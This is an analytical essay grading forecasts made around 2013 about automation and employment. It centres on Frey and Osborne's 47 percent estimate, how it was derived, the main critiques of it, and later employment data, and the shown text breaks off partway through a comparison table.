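# How the automation and labor-market forecasts of around 2013 turned out

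## The forecasts made around 2013 and how to grade them

Between 2011 and 2014, a number of economists, technologists and business scholars, most of them American, published forecasts of how computers would change work, schooling and science. Some of the books sold very well, and an Oxford estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at risk has appeared in speeches and newspaper articles ever since. Most of the forecasts covered the next ten or twenty years or had no date. By December 2026, enough time has passed to check many of them against records of jobs, wages and enrolment.

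The forecasters wrote during a slow recovery in the US job market. The recession that began in December 2007 officially ended in June 2009, but unemployment was still above 7 percent in the autumn of 2013. The new jobs also paid less than the old ones. Brookings reported in *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?* (2013) that mid-wage occupations accounted for about 60 percent of the jobs lost in the downturn, while low-wage jobs accounted for 73 percent of those added in the recovery.

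Meanwhile computers kept doing things experts had thought were a long way off. In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Six years earlier the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used a left turn across oncoming traffic as their example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. In February 2011 IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* That autumn Stanford University offered a free online course in artificial intelligence, and well over 100,000 people signed up.

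Several of the forecasters understandably linked the weak labor market to the surprising new machines. In the first chapter of his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen called young people's trouble finding work "a harbinger of the new world of work to come". At the time, the weak labor market could also be explained as the lingering effect of a very deep recession. Much of the grading depends on which explanation was correct.

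### The forecasters

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT started much of the discussion with a short book, *Race Against the Machine* (2011). They argued that digital technology was advancing faster than workers and companies could adjust, and that this helped explain why output and profits had recovered but employment had not. Their sequel, *The Second Machine Age* (2014), compared the effect of computers on mental work to the effect of the Industrial Revolution on physical work.

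Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University, published *Average Is Over* in September 2013. He expected the labor market to divide people whose skills complement intelligent machines from everyone else. According to The Daily Beast's review that month, he predicted that 10 to 15 percent of Americans would be extremely wealthy, and that most of the rest would have stagnant or falling wages, along with plenty of cheap fun and education.

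Five days after Cowen's book came out, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University released *The Future of Employment* (2013), the paper behind the 47 percent figure. They estimated a probability of computerisation for each of 702 US occupations.

David Autor, also of MIT, wrote more about past decades than about coming ones. But he had supplied much of the theory that the others used, and his account of why middle-paid jobs were shrinking implied that they would keep shrinking. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) extended one of his analyses from ten years earlier with newer data, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's advice, "If you must forecast, forecast often."

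Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was the best-known dissenter. In a 2012 paper, and later in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that computers would not match the great inventions of the century after 1870 and that growth would stay slow. He and the MIT pair made opposite forecasts about productivity, which makes both easier to test.

Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford computer scientist who had led Google's self-driving car project, co-taught the 2011 online course and founded Udacity. He expected online teaching to leave the world with a handful of universities. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, known for his theory of how newcomers with cheaper products displace established firms, expected online teaching to bankrupt a large share of American colleges.

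### Terms

Autor and Price define a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". An occupation is a job title that covers many tasks. A bank teller, for example, counts cash, checks identities, answers questions and sells loans. Machines usually take over individual tasks, but statistical agencies count people by occupation, so a machine can change an occupation a great deal without much effect on the headcount.

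Here a "routine" task is one that machines can accomplish by following explicit programmed rules, the definition Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) gave in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. Bookkeeping and fitting a windshield on an assembly line are both routine. The definition doesn't depend on how easy or dull the work feels. Most adults can clean a hotel room with little training, but the task is nonroutine because nobody can write down all the rules for doing it.

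In 2003, steering a car through city traffic was a standard example of nonroutine work. Autor and colleagues had in mind software that follows step-by-step instructions. They mentioned programs that learn to recognize patterns, such as neural networks, only in a footnote, as having played little part so far. Frey and Osborne started from the premise that such programs had since begun to do nonroutine work too, which accounts for much of the difference between their forecast and Autor's.

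Technical feasibility means that a machine could do the work, while adoption means that employers or customers use it at scale. Frey and Osborne estimated only feasibility, writing that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They also listed reasons why adoption might lag, including cheap labor, regulation and public resistance. In one of their examples, the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records in 2011 after doctors resisted it. In another, from the sixteenth century, Queen Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the knitting frame he had invented because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects.

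O\*NET is the US government's database of the tasks, skills and conditions of each occupation. The 2010 version covered 903 occupations. Labor market analysts compiled the first data, and surveys of workers and other experts keep them up to date. Each entry combines ratings on fixed scales with written descriptions of what people in the job do. The database does not measure whether a machine could do a job, so anyone who uses it to estimate that has to add their own judgement about what machines can do.

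A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Someone asking in 2013 what software would do to paralegals could look at telephone operators, whose work computers largely took over, or at occupations that computers changed but did not eliminate. The two classes lead to very different forecasts, and few of the forecasters explained their choice. A forecast's horizon is the date or period by which it was supposed to come true.

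Cash machines show why these distinctions matter. Suppose that in 1970, a year after the first American cash machine opened, somebody had forecast that machines would hand out most of the banks' cash by 1980 and that tellers would then disappear. The forecast would have been right about feasibility. Autor and colleagues observed that the machines had supplanted many of a teller's functions even though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. It would have been years early about adoption, since the United States had roughly 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010. It would have been wrong about net jobs. The economist James Bessen counted about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

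Teller employment fell after 2010, to fewer than 400,000 by the early 2020s, as customers switched to banking on their phones. A 1970 forecast about teller jobs would look far more accurate if its target date had been 2025 instead of 1980, though partly because of smartphones, which nobody had in mind at the time.

### Grading rules

The first step in grading a forecast is to state the claim as its author first published it. Forecasts become more definite as people repeat them, and many readers came to remember Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as the share of jobs that would vanish, rather than the share at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne did not always keep the two ideas apart. In their introduction they wrote that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated", a much bolder claim than their disclaimer, forty pages later, that they were not estimating how many jobs would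 actually be automated. Where an author made both a strong and a weak claim, each needs its own grade.

Each forecast also has to be graded against its time horizon. Frey and Osborne wrote "perhaps a decade or two", which from September 2013 means 2023 to 2033. It is fair to count a forecast with a range as failed only after the later date has passed, although one can already say in 2026 whether events are running behind. If an author wrote only "soon", ten years is a generous reading.

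Next, the grader chooses the data that would settle the matter before looking at the results, because with enough statistics to choose from, a grader can find some support for almost any forecast. For truck driving, the right measure of adoption is the amount of freight that moves without a driver, and the right measure of jobs is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of truck drivers. The grader then judges feasibility, adoption and net jobs separately.

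| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The horizon has passed, or the event has already happened, and the data match the claim |
| Partly right | The direction was correct but the size or timing was well off, or only some parts of a compound claim held |
| Wrong | The horizon has passed and the data contradict the claim |
| Still open | The horizon lies beyond December 2026 and the data do not yet decide the matter |
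| Not gradable | The wording is too vague for any data to contradict it |

"Not gradable" is a criticism of the forecast, not a near miss, because a forecast too vague to be wrong should get no credit for avoiding error.

### An author grades his own book

In February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, Cowen published *Predictions from Average is Over* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The post lists 15 predictions from his 2013 book, ranging from a breakthrough in artificial intelligence to the growing importance of marketing and a revival of amateur science. He wrote that not all had come true, but that "many have or others are on the verge of realization". The list is useful because few forecasters go back to their old predictions, but it has problems as a scorecard despite Cowen's candor.

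The main problem is selection. If an author makes sixty forecasts in a book and fifteen come true, a list of only those fifteen shows a perfect record, although the book's success rate is 25 percent. Cowen did not pick only successes, but he chose his forecasts ten years later, from memory or from the text, knowing what had happened. Readers also select unintentionally, because they keep quoting forecasts that came true and forget those that failed.

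Vague wording also makes the forecasts harder to grade. One item on Cowen's list is that marketing "will continue to rise in relative importance". That could reasonably refer to marketing's share of employment, its share of company spending or the pay of marketers, which need not move together. An author grading his own forecasts knows what he meant and will tend, in good faith, to settle such questions in his own favor, but another judge may not. Commoncog's summary of *Average is Over* for business readers left out the chapters on AI, education and science as too speculative and concluded that the book's guesses about technology had aged badly. Those subjects make up about half of Cowen's list.

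Several items on the list fairly restate what Cowen wrote in 2013. Commoncog quotes the book's description of marketing as "the seminal sector for our future economy", and The Daily Beast reported in 2013 that Cowen expected skilled managers to become prized employees. The item on machine assessment also matches. Brookings quoted his expectation that employers would measure workers' value with "a sometimes oppressive precision", and The American Interest described the automated ratings that would expose poor performers.

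Other items changed over time. The seventh is that many corporations will be able to dismiss large numbers of workers without losing output. In 2013 this was mainly an explanation of layoffs that had already happened. In *Your new robot overlords*, the journalist Ronald Bailey quotes Cowen's view that the financial crash had revealed that many workers "had been overemployed relative to their skills". By February 2023, after a winter of large layoffs at technology companies, the idea looked like a successful prediction.

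The sixth item is that "quiet quitting", doing the minimum a job requires, "will be a thing". The phrase became popular only in 2022, which Cowen acknowledged with the words "what we now call". The reviews in Brookings, The Daily Beast and The American Interest don't mention such a forecast. They do describe close measurement of workers, which would seem to make it harder to do only the minimum.

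Even the first item, on the growing "power and generality" of artificial intelligence, is worded more like 2023 than 2013. In his opening chapter, Cowen wrote that progress rested on "an integration of capabilities rather than on any one thing" that people might call artificial intelligence. The restatement has some basis, because he also expected computers to understand ordinary language before long, but a grader should work from what he wrote in 2013.

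A forecast's timing can shift too. In the 2023 list, intelligent machines "soon" become effective producers of science. The Kirk Center's review of *Average Is Over* also used "soon" for computer-made theories, but the sentence it quotes from the book, about science coming to resemble religion and magic, begins with "Eventually".

Cowen left some of his forecasts off the list. The opening chapter describes a phone that vibrates each time the other person in a conversation lies, and a pocket device that a woman consults during a date to learn how much she likes the man. He hedged some of these, and they are not central to the book. The forecast of stagnant or falling wages for most Americans is central, or close to it, but it is not on the list either. The nearest item is the second, that labor market returns will go to people able and willing to work with artificial intelligence, which covers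 only the people who gain. The forecast for everyone else is easier to test, because the government publishes wages for the bottom and middle of the distribution as well as the top.

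## How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47 percent

O\*NET has no rating for how easily a machine could do a job, and earlier attempts to answer a similar question from its ratings alone had produced some odd results. One ranking of jobs by how easily companies could move them overseas put lawyers and judges near the top and data entry keyers near the bottom. The alternative was to judge every occupation by hand, but Frey and Osborne worried that researchers who did this might unconsciously bias the results toward their own beliefs. So they had experts judge a small sample of occupations, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to the rest based on the O\*NET ratings.

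### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

The experts were machine learning researchers who attended a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. For each of 70 occupations, the group read the O\*NET job description and task list and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They allowed for employers simplifying the tasks first. Frey and Osborne included only occupations whose labels they felt sure about, so the sample was not random.

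The group gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including cashiers, fast food cooks, paralegals, taxi drivers, loan officers and technical writers. It gave a 0 to 33, including doctors, lawyers, clergy, plumbers, childcare workers and waiters.

The algorithm needed information that O\*NET records in the same form for every occupation to extend the labels. Frey and Osborne argued that three kinds of work would be hard to automate for another decade or two, and they chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent these "bottlenecks".

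| Bottleneck | O\*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

Robots of the time had trouble handling irregular objects, working in cluttered rooms, and recovering after they dropped something. Software could already produce new pictures and tunes, but nobody could define what makes a new idea valuable clearly enough to program it. Chatbots had not yet convinced the judges of the annual Loebner Prize competition that they were human. Most of the ratings measure how much of an ability the job demands. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly into crates is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

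Each occupation now had nine numbers, and 70 of the occupations also had a label. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, a method that estimates unknown labels from the known labels of similar cases. It gives every occupation a hidden score, *f*, which can be any positive or negative number. Occupations with similar ratings get similar values of *f*, and the method looks for values that fit the labels. A formula then turns *f* into a probability between 0 and 1:

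P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 0.5 when *f* is 0, about 0.94 when *f* is 2.75, and about 0.06 when *f* is −2.75. These figures treat *f* as a single value, but the method averages over a range of plausible values. An occupation unlike any in the sample gets a probability near 0.5. The classifier can also pick up combinations of ratings, which ordinary logistic regression misses because it only adds up the nine ratings with a weight on each. For example, originality might matter only in jobs that need little dexterity.

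Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. They measured roughly the chance that an occupation labeled 1 gets a higher probability than one labeled 0, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Theirs scored 0.894, and logistic regression scored 0.827. These scores are good evidence that the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that the labels were correct, since the classifier would have scored just as well if the panel had consistently overrated machines. Handel, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists the lack of any external validation first among the study's weaknesses in the presentation *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*.

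Frey and Osborne treated the experts' labels as fallible, so the classifier's estimates could also contradict them. Waiters had a label of 0 but a probability of 0.94. Seven occupations with a label of 1 had probabilities below 0.7, including surveyors (0.38), judicial law clerks (0.41) and drivers of light delivery trucks (0.69).

The experts read that accountants and auditors examine and interpret financial records to give advice or prepare statements, and they labeled the occupation 1, for automatable. The classifier then gave it a 0.94 probability of automation. Frey and Osborne had set the threshold for "high risk" at 0.7, so they counted all the country's accountants and auditors, more than a million people, in the total. Telemarketers had no expert label, but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.99 from their ratings alone, the highest of the 702 occupations.

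Finally, Frey and Osborne added up the jobs in each probability range. The 702 occupations employed 138.44 million people in 2010. About 320 of the occupations had a probability of automation of 0.7 or more, and they accounted for 47 percent of the jobs, or roughly 65 million. Another 19 percent of the jobs were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent were in occupations below 0.3.

### How much depends on the cut-off

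The 47 percent includes either all of an occupation's workers or none of them, so it counts personal care aides, with an automation probability of 0.74, but not hotel maids, at 0.69. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) recalculated the total for a range of cut-offs. They also replaced the Gaussian process with two simpler models, a standard logistic regression and an extended version with squared terms and a few interactions.

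| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Logistic regression | Extended logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.6 | 59.7% | 55.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

The figure at 0.7 is 48.2 percent instead of 47 because Coelli and Borland counted only employees and left out the self-employed.

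Any cut-off is arbitrary, and moving this one from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total from nearly two-thirds of jobs to less than a third. The simpler models give higher totals at 0.7, so the choice of algorithm did not inflate the 47 percent figure. All three models put roughly half of jobs above 0.7, probably more because 53 percent of the labels marked occupations as automatable than because of the mathematics.

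### Criticisms of the method

Coelli and Borland doubted that the experts knew enough about the jobs they were labelling. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for accountants, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes in operations. It is hard to see how anyone in 2013 could have thought that machines could do all 17. Frey and Osborne also do not explain how the experts settled disagreements.

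Telling the experts to assume plentiful data made matters worse. Finding things out is a large part of many jobs, and the instruction in effect removed this hard part before the experts judged the rest. Coelli and Borland counted 13 professional and technical occupations among those labeled automatable, and 12 of them rated average or higher in O\*NET for getting information.

Some of this criticism is weaker now. In 2019 Coelli and Borland could say that most people thought AI would not take over interpretation. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, estimates that robots or language models can now reach about 80 percent of job tasks, measured by working time. The label for accountants now looks much less strange. Still, the experts were asked about the equipment of 2013, which could not do what today's language models do.

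A second objection is that the method treats everyone in an occupation as having the same job. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage used an international survey of individual workers' tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a probability for each worker. They found that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, with 6 percent in Korea and 12 percent in Austria. For the United States, the same economists found in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017) that the share fell from 38 percent to 9 percent once they counted tasks within occupations, using a 70 percent threshold for both figures. According to Das Progressive Zentrum's *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, they attribute the drop to people in the same occupation specializing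 in different tasks that are hard to automate.

Coelli and Borland, who had no wish to defend Frey and Osborne, warned against treating the 9 percent as a correction of the 47, as many readers had. The survey data behind the 9 percent sort workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and cover a limited set of tasks. For example, one group might contain both cashiers, whom Frey and Osborne put at 0.97, and shop supervisors, at 0.28. If the survey questions don't distinguish them, both get a probability in between, and the cashiers drop below 0.7 without any new information about cashiers. Coelli and Borland concluded that most of the gap comes from this blurring rather than from variety among workers in the same occupation.

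In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) also objected that the 9 percent study used workers' sex, age, education and income as inputs, so that a female taxi driver with a doctorate would seem safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven for decades. They also replied to a 2018 study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which put 14 percent of jobs at high risk of automation. That study gave a further 32 percent of jobs a risk of between 50 and 70 percent, so lowering the cut-off for high risk to 50 percent would raise its total to 46 percent.

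They also made a more general argument, which they developed in 2023, that employers rarely automate a job by building a machine that copies the worker task by task. Electric street lights controlled from substations eliminated lamplighters without any machine that could carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Counting the share of a lamplighter's tasks that a machine could do would have made the job look safe. This is a good argument against low estimates that rely on counting tasks, but it doesn't support the 47 percent, because the workshop also worked from lists of tasks, with some allowance for simplification. The 9 percent and 14 percent estimates both build on the same 70 labels, so neither is an independent check on the experts.

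The third problem is that the model's probabilities of automation rise with finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work space. Frey and Osborne chose these variables because they expected jobs that demand them to be hard to automate. Average manual dexterity is 22 in their low-risk group, 34 in the medium group and 36 in the high-risk group. Social perceptiveness falls as expected, from 51 to 41 to 37. Roofers, who work with their hands in awkward places, have an estimated probability of automation of 0.90.

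Coelli and Borland found that the three physical ratings had no clear relation to the experts' labels. The ratings became positively related to automation risk only when the classifier extended the labels to all the occupations. The likely reason is that manual jobs tend to score low on originality and social skills, so the classifier marks them as automatable. Coelli and Borland got much weaker versions of the same result from simpler models, and they suspected the labels more than the algorithm. They raised a deeper problem in a footnote. A single real bottleneck is enough to stop automation, however easy the rest of the job may be, and it isn't clear that the classifier could represent that.

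This flaw matters more in hindsight. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation. They accepted that AI could now replace people in many on-screen social tasks and in creative work that recombines existing ideas, but thought complex physical work was still relatively safe. The social and creative ratings had done most to separate safe jobs from risky ones in 2013, so the model relied most on the two bottlenecks that weakened first. It had given software developers a 0.04 probability of automation and reporters 0.11. The physical bottleneck, which the model had backwards, held up best.

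### Was it a forecast?

Frey and Osborne declined to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate or to forecast changes in the mix of occupations. But they suggested reading their probabilities as "a rough timeline", with computers likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon". They described a first wave that would replace most transportation and logistics workers, the bulk of office support staff and much factory labor. A plateau would follow, and then a second wave once engineers had worked out how to give computers creative and social intelligence.

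The method doesn't support a timeline. The experts judged what existing equipment could do, the ratings described jobs as they were in 2010, and the classifier calculated how likely each occupation was to belong with those labelled automatable. A probability of 0.94 measures confidence that machines could do the job, not when they would. Frey and Osborne added "perhaps a decade or two" afterwards, based on their own judgement. They inferred the plateau from the small number of occupations with middling probabilities, reading that gap as a pause between waves of automation. Coelli and Borland thought it much more likely that the gap came from the formula, which pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, and from a sample split almost evenly between the two labels.

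Critics misread the probabilities as well. Handel quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in 2017 took the paper to mean that the number of American grounds workers would fall from a million to 50,000. The paper gives landscapers and groundskeepers a probability of 0.95, and Brooks seems to have treated it as the share of jobs that would go. He made a better point when he said he knew of no robots doing that work and no realistic demonstrations of any. Handel also found it unclear whether the paper implied mass unemployment or mass movement between jobs. Its conclusion suggests movement between jobs, since Frey and Osborne expected low-skill workers to move into tasks that need creative and social intelligence.

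Frey and Osborne's later accounts of the study conflict. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote in 2018, adding that they had given no timeline, which is hard to square with the study's phrase "a decade or two". They compared their figure with what someone might have estimated in 1900, when over 40 percent of the American workforce was in agriculture. Less than 2 percent is now, but that decline took most of a century. By 2020 Frey was telling the New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", though he still separated jobs at risk from jobs that employers would in fact automate. He had gone further in a report for the bank Citi, in which, according to Axios' *Expert doubles down*, he wrote that retail work was likely to vanish in the coming decades.

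The people around Frey and Osborne also treated the 47 percent figure as more than an estimate of technical feasibility. Their own institute, the Oxford Martin School, called it "a startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019). In 2015 the two had helped the BBC build an online tool, "Will a robot take your job?", which gave visitors the estimate for their own occupation. Few visitors can have thought that estimate measured only technical feasibility.

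It seems fairest to grade two claims separately. The weaker is that machines could do the work of 47 percent of 2010's jobs within a decade or two. Two decades would run to about 2033, so this forecast about technology is still open. The stronger is that computers would actually replace the high-risk occupations "relatively soon", which can be tested against employment records. For physical work, the weaker claim is already much closer to coming true than the stronger one. Anthropic found that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with human workers on cost in only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

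## What happened to the occupations rated at high risk

The occupations Frey and Osborne rated at high risk employed roughly 65 million Americans in 2010. If computers had begun to replace those workers "relatively soon", employment in these occupations should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than in others. Slower growth is the fairer test, because employment in an occupation also depends on population, incomes and the business cycle. Restaurants, for example, can hire more cooks even while machines take over part of the cooking.

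### Job growth before the pandemic

Coelli and Borland tested whether the occupations rated at higher risk grew more slowly. They used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment counts to calculate how much 701 of the 702 occupations grew between 2013 and 2018, leaving out hunters and trappers, which the government doesn't count. They then ran regressions to see whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities helped explain the differences in growth, giving larger occupations more weight.

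Occupations with higher automation probabilities tended to grow more slowly. With no other factors taken into account, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a probability of 0, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006). But the probabilities explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth, and the high-risk occupations as a group still grew by about 7.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for all the others.

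Coelli and Borland then used the older distinction between routine and nonroutine work to sort occupations into four groups: nonroutine mental work (managers, professionals and technicians), routine mental work (office and sales jobs), routine manual work (mostly factory jobs) and nonroutine manual work (such as cleaning, food service and personal care). Employment in routine mental work grew by only about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent. Once the regression included these groups, the effect of Frey and Osborne's probability shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant. The four groups alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation in growth, and adding the probability raised this to 8.4 percent.

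The probability added so little because it largely repeated the older classification. Frey and Osborne had put 81 percent of employment in routine mental work at high risk, but only 12 percent in nonroutine mental work. They had described the existing frameworks as inadequate for technology that goes beyond routine tasks, but over these five years the older classification did as well without their probabilities.

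The 2.7-point estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be as large as the original 6.6, and five years is a short time to judge a forecast of "perhaps a decade or two". But when Coelli and Borland extended the period back to 2010, the probability was no better a predictor. The estimate turned positive once they separated routine from nonroutine jobs, although it was even less precise.

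The most striking miss was personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life. Frey and Osborne gave them a 0.74 probability of automation, but the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018.

Coelli and Borland also tested Frey and Osborne's theory that physical demands make jobs harder to automate, although the probabilities from Frey and Osborne's classifier were higher for physically demanding jobs. They divided jobs into thirds by how much dexterity and awkward positioning they require. The third with the lowest requirements grew 6.3 points less than the middle third, consistent with the theory. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the most physically demanding third did not grow faster than the middle third.

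The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared employment growth in 38 broad occupations across 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent on average in the half of the occupations at higher risk of automation and by 18 percent in the other half. The OECD concluded that its risk estimates had predicted job growth well.

The OECD used the ratings behind its own estimate that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk, not Frey and Osborne's. In this comparison, "high risk" meant the top half of the ranking, so the result can't show whether 14 percent or 47 percent was the right total. The averages give small and large occupations equal weight, which matters because total employment grew by 8.4 percent when the OECD weighted occupations by size and by 12 percent when it did not.

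Some individual results were odd. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half their jobs above the OECD's high-risk threshold, yet they grew faster than every occupation except information technology professionals. The largest decline, 13.5 percent, was among "other clerical support workers", who ranked only fifteenth for risk.

Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth. The OECD suggested that automation had raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand. It found that productivity had grown faster in the countries with more jobs at risk. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because poorer countries in Eastern Europe had both more routine factory work and more room for productivity to catch up.

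### Records of automation and unemployment

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports of how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019, because employment counts can't show whether machines took over any work. They tested two published measures of vulnerability to automation alongside pay, employment and O\*NET's descriptions of each job.

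Pay, employment and the vulnerability measures together explained about 15 percent of the variation in reported automation. The best 25 O\*NET features explained about 55 percent, and adding the vulnerability measures improved this only a little. The strongest feature was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which is more typical of assembly lines than of artificial intelligence. The features that predicted automation did not change over the two decades, and jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose workers or pay.

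Hanson acknowledged on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the experts' standards in *Automation* may have drifted, so that an office they called moderately automated in 2019 might have seemed highly automated in 1999. This makes the finding that the average level of automation stayed flat shaky. Drift matters less for comparisons between jobs, provided it was the same for all of them. In May 2025 he added a note to a later post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, reporting that five more years of data did not change the results much.

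Freeman and Ganguli (2020), in *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, likewise found that an occupation's initial degree of automation and repetitiveness was only weakly related to its employment growth from 2005 to 2015. They also found that most of the change in what Americans did at work took place within occupations. If employers mostly rearrange the tasks within a job, even an accurate rating of its exposure to automation will be a poor predictor of how many people it employs.

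An occupation can also grow while many of its workers lose their jobs, if employers replace them with people who have newer skills. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore collected monthly records from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. For each broad occupation, state and month, they calculated unemployment risk:

unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

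Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in unemployment risk. The best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 percent. Frank and colleagues combined a dozen scores from different studies, and these explained 29.8 percent. A model with only education, job skills, state, month and year explained 57.4 percent, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5 percent. They took this as evidence that technology contributed to unemployment and that each score captured a different part of its effect.

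Crediting the scores with the combined model's results seems too generous. Frank and colleagues chose the model's weights to fit unemployment that had already happened, and the data they held back to test it came from the same years. Nobody in 2013 could have known which weights to use. In the full model, Frey and Osborne's probability had a negative weight, meaning that with everything else held constant, a higher probability of automation went with a lower risk of unemployment.

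But the 0.1 percent figure is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne. The state records use broad categories such as "computer and mathematical occupations", so the test could not capture differences between the jobs within each category. The data also stop in 2020, before employers could buy software that writes competent prose.

### The Chicago Fed's 70 occupations

The most direct recent check is *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, July 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It compares employment in 2019 and 2024 for occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated. The comparison starts in 2019 because the government changed its occupation codes after 2018.

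Broady and colleagues drew their occupations from a study by Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, who had analyzed 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from 2024. Tomlinson's team gave each occupation an "AI applicability score" based on how much of its work people were successfully using Copilot for, and listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. Broady and colleagues matched 70 of those 80 to Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

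| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Average employment change, 2019–24 | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

The averages come from the paper, and the medians are calculated from its figures for each occupation. Low-risk occupations did much better than the rest on average, but the difference in medians is smaller, and half of the low-risk occupations lost workers. Moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones on both measures, the opposite of what a useful risk scale should show.

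Telemarketing had the highest probability of automation in the Frey and Osborne study, and its employment fell the most, by 51 percent. Employment fell by 47 percent for switchboard operators and 33 percent for proofreaders. The largest increase was also in the high-risk group. The number of fashion and other models rose by 131 percent, despite a probability of 0.98, and their average pay rose by 124 percent. Without models, the average change in employment for the high-risk group would be about −6 percent instead of −3. Without prosthodontists, the dentists who make replacement teeth, the low-risk average would fall from 8 percent to 5.

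One occupation can move an average this much because Broady and colleagues counted each occupation equally, regardless of how many people work in it. When the question is about jobs, losing half the telemarketers should count for much more than losing half the dredge operators.

The selection of occupations is a bigger problem, because they come from the extremes of a scale that measures how useful a chatbot is for the work, not the risk that Frey and Osborne rated. The high-risk group therefore combines telephone and clerical jobs at one end with roofers, pile driver operators and dishwashers at the other. It leaves out cashiers and accountants, who held millions of the jobs that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk. The 70 occupations together had about 12.5 million workers in 2024, less than a tenth of the workforce that Frey and Osborne rated.

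The period also makes the results hard to interpret. Employment in the occupations with the lowest applicability scores fell by 9.5 percent in 2020 alone, and by 2024 it was still slightly below its 2019 level. Telemarketers, baggage porters and passenger attendants all lost jobs, but the pandemic probably contributed more than automation to some of those losses. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so only about the last two of the five years could show an effect of generative AI.

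Broady and colleagues describe the scores as measures of exposure and don't attribute the changes to automation. Their figures show that high-risk occupations didn't collapse together, but they don't show whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities predicted job losses across the economy.

### The newly exposed jobs

The Microsoft data show more clearly how the set of exposed jobs has changed since 2013. The table compares Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the Copilot scores for eight occupations. The Copilot scores run from 0 to 0.49 in the sample.

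| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | AI applicability score | Employment change, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |
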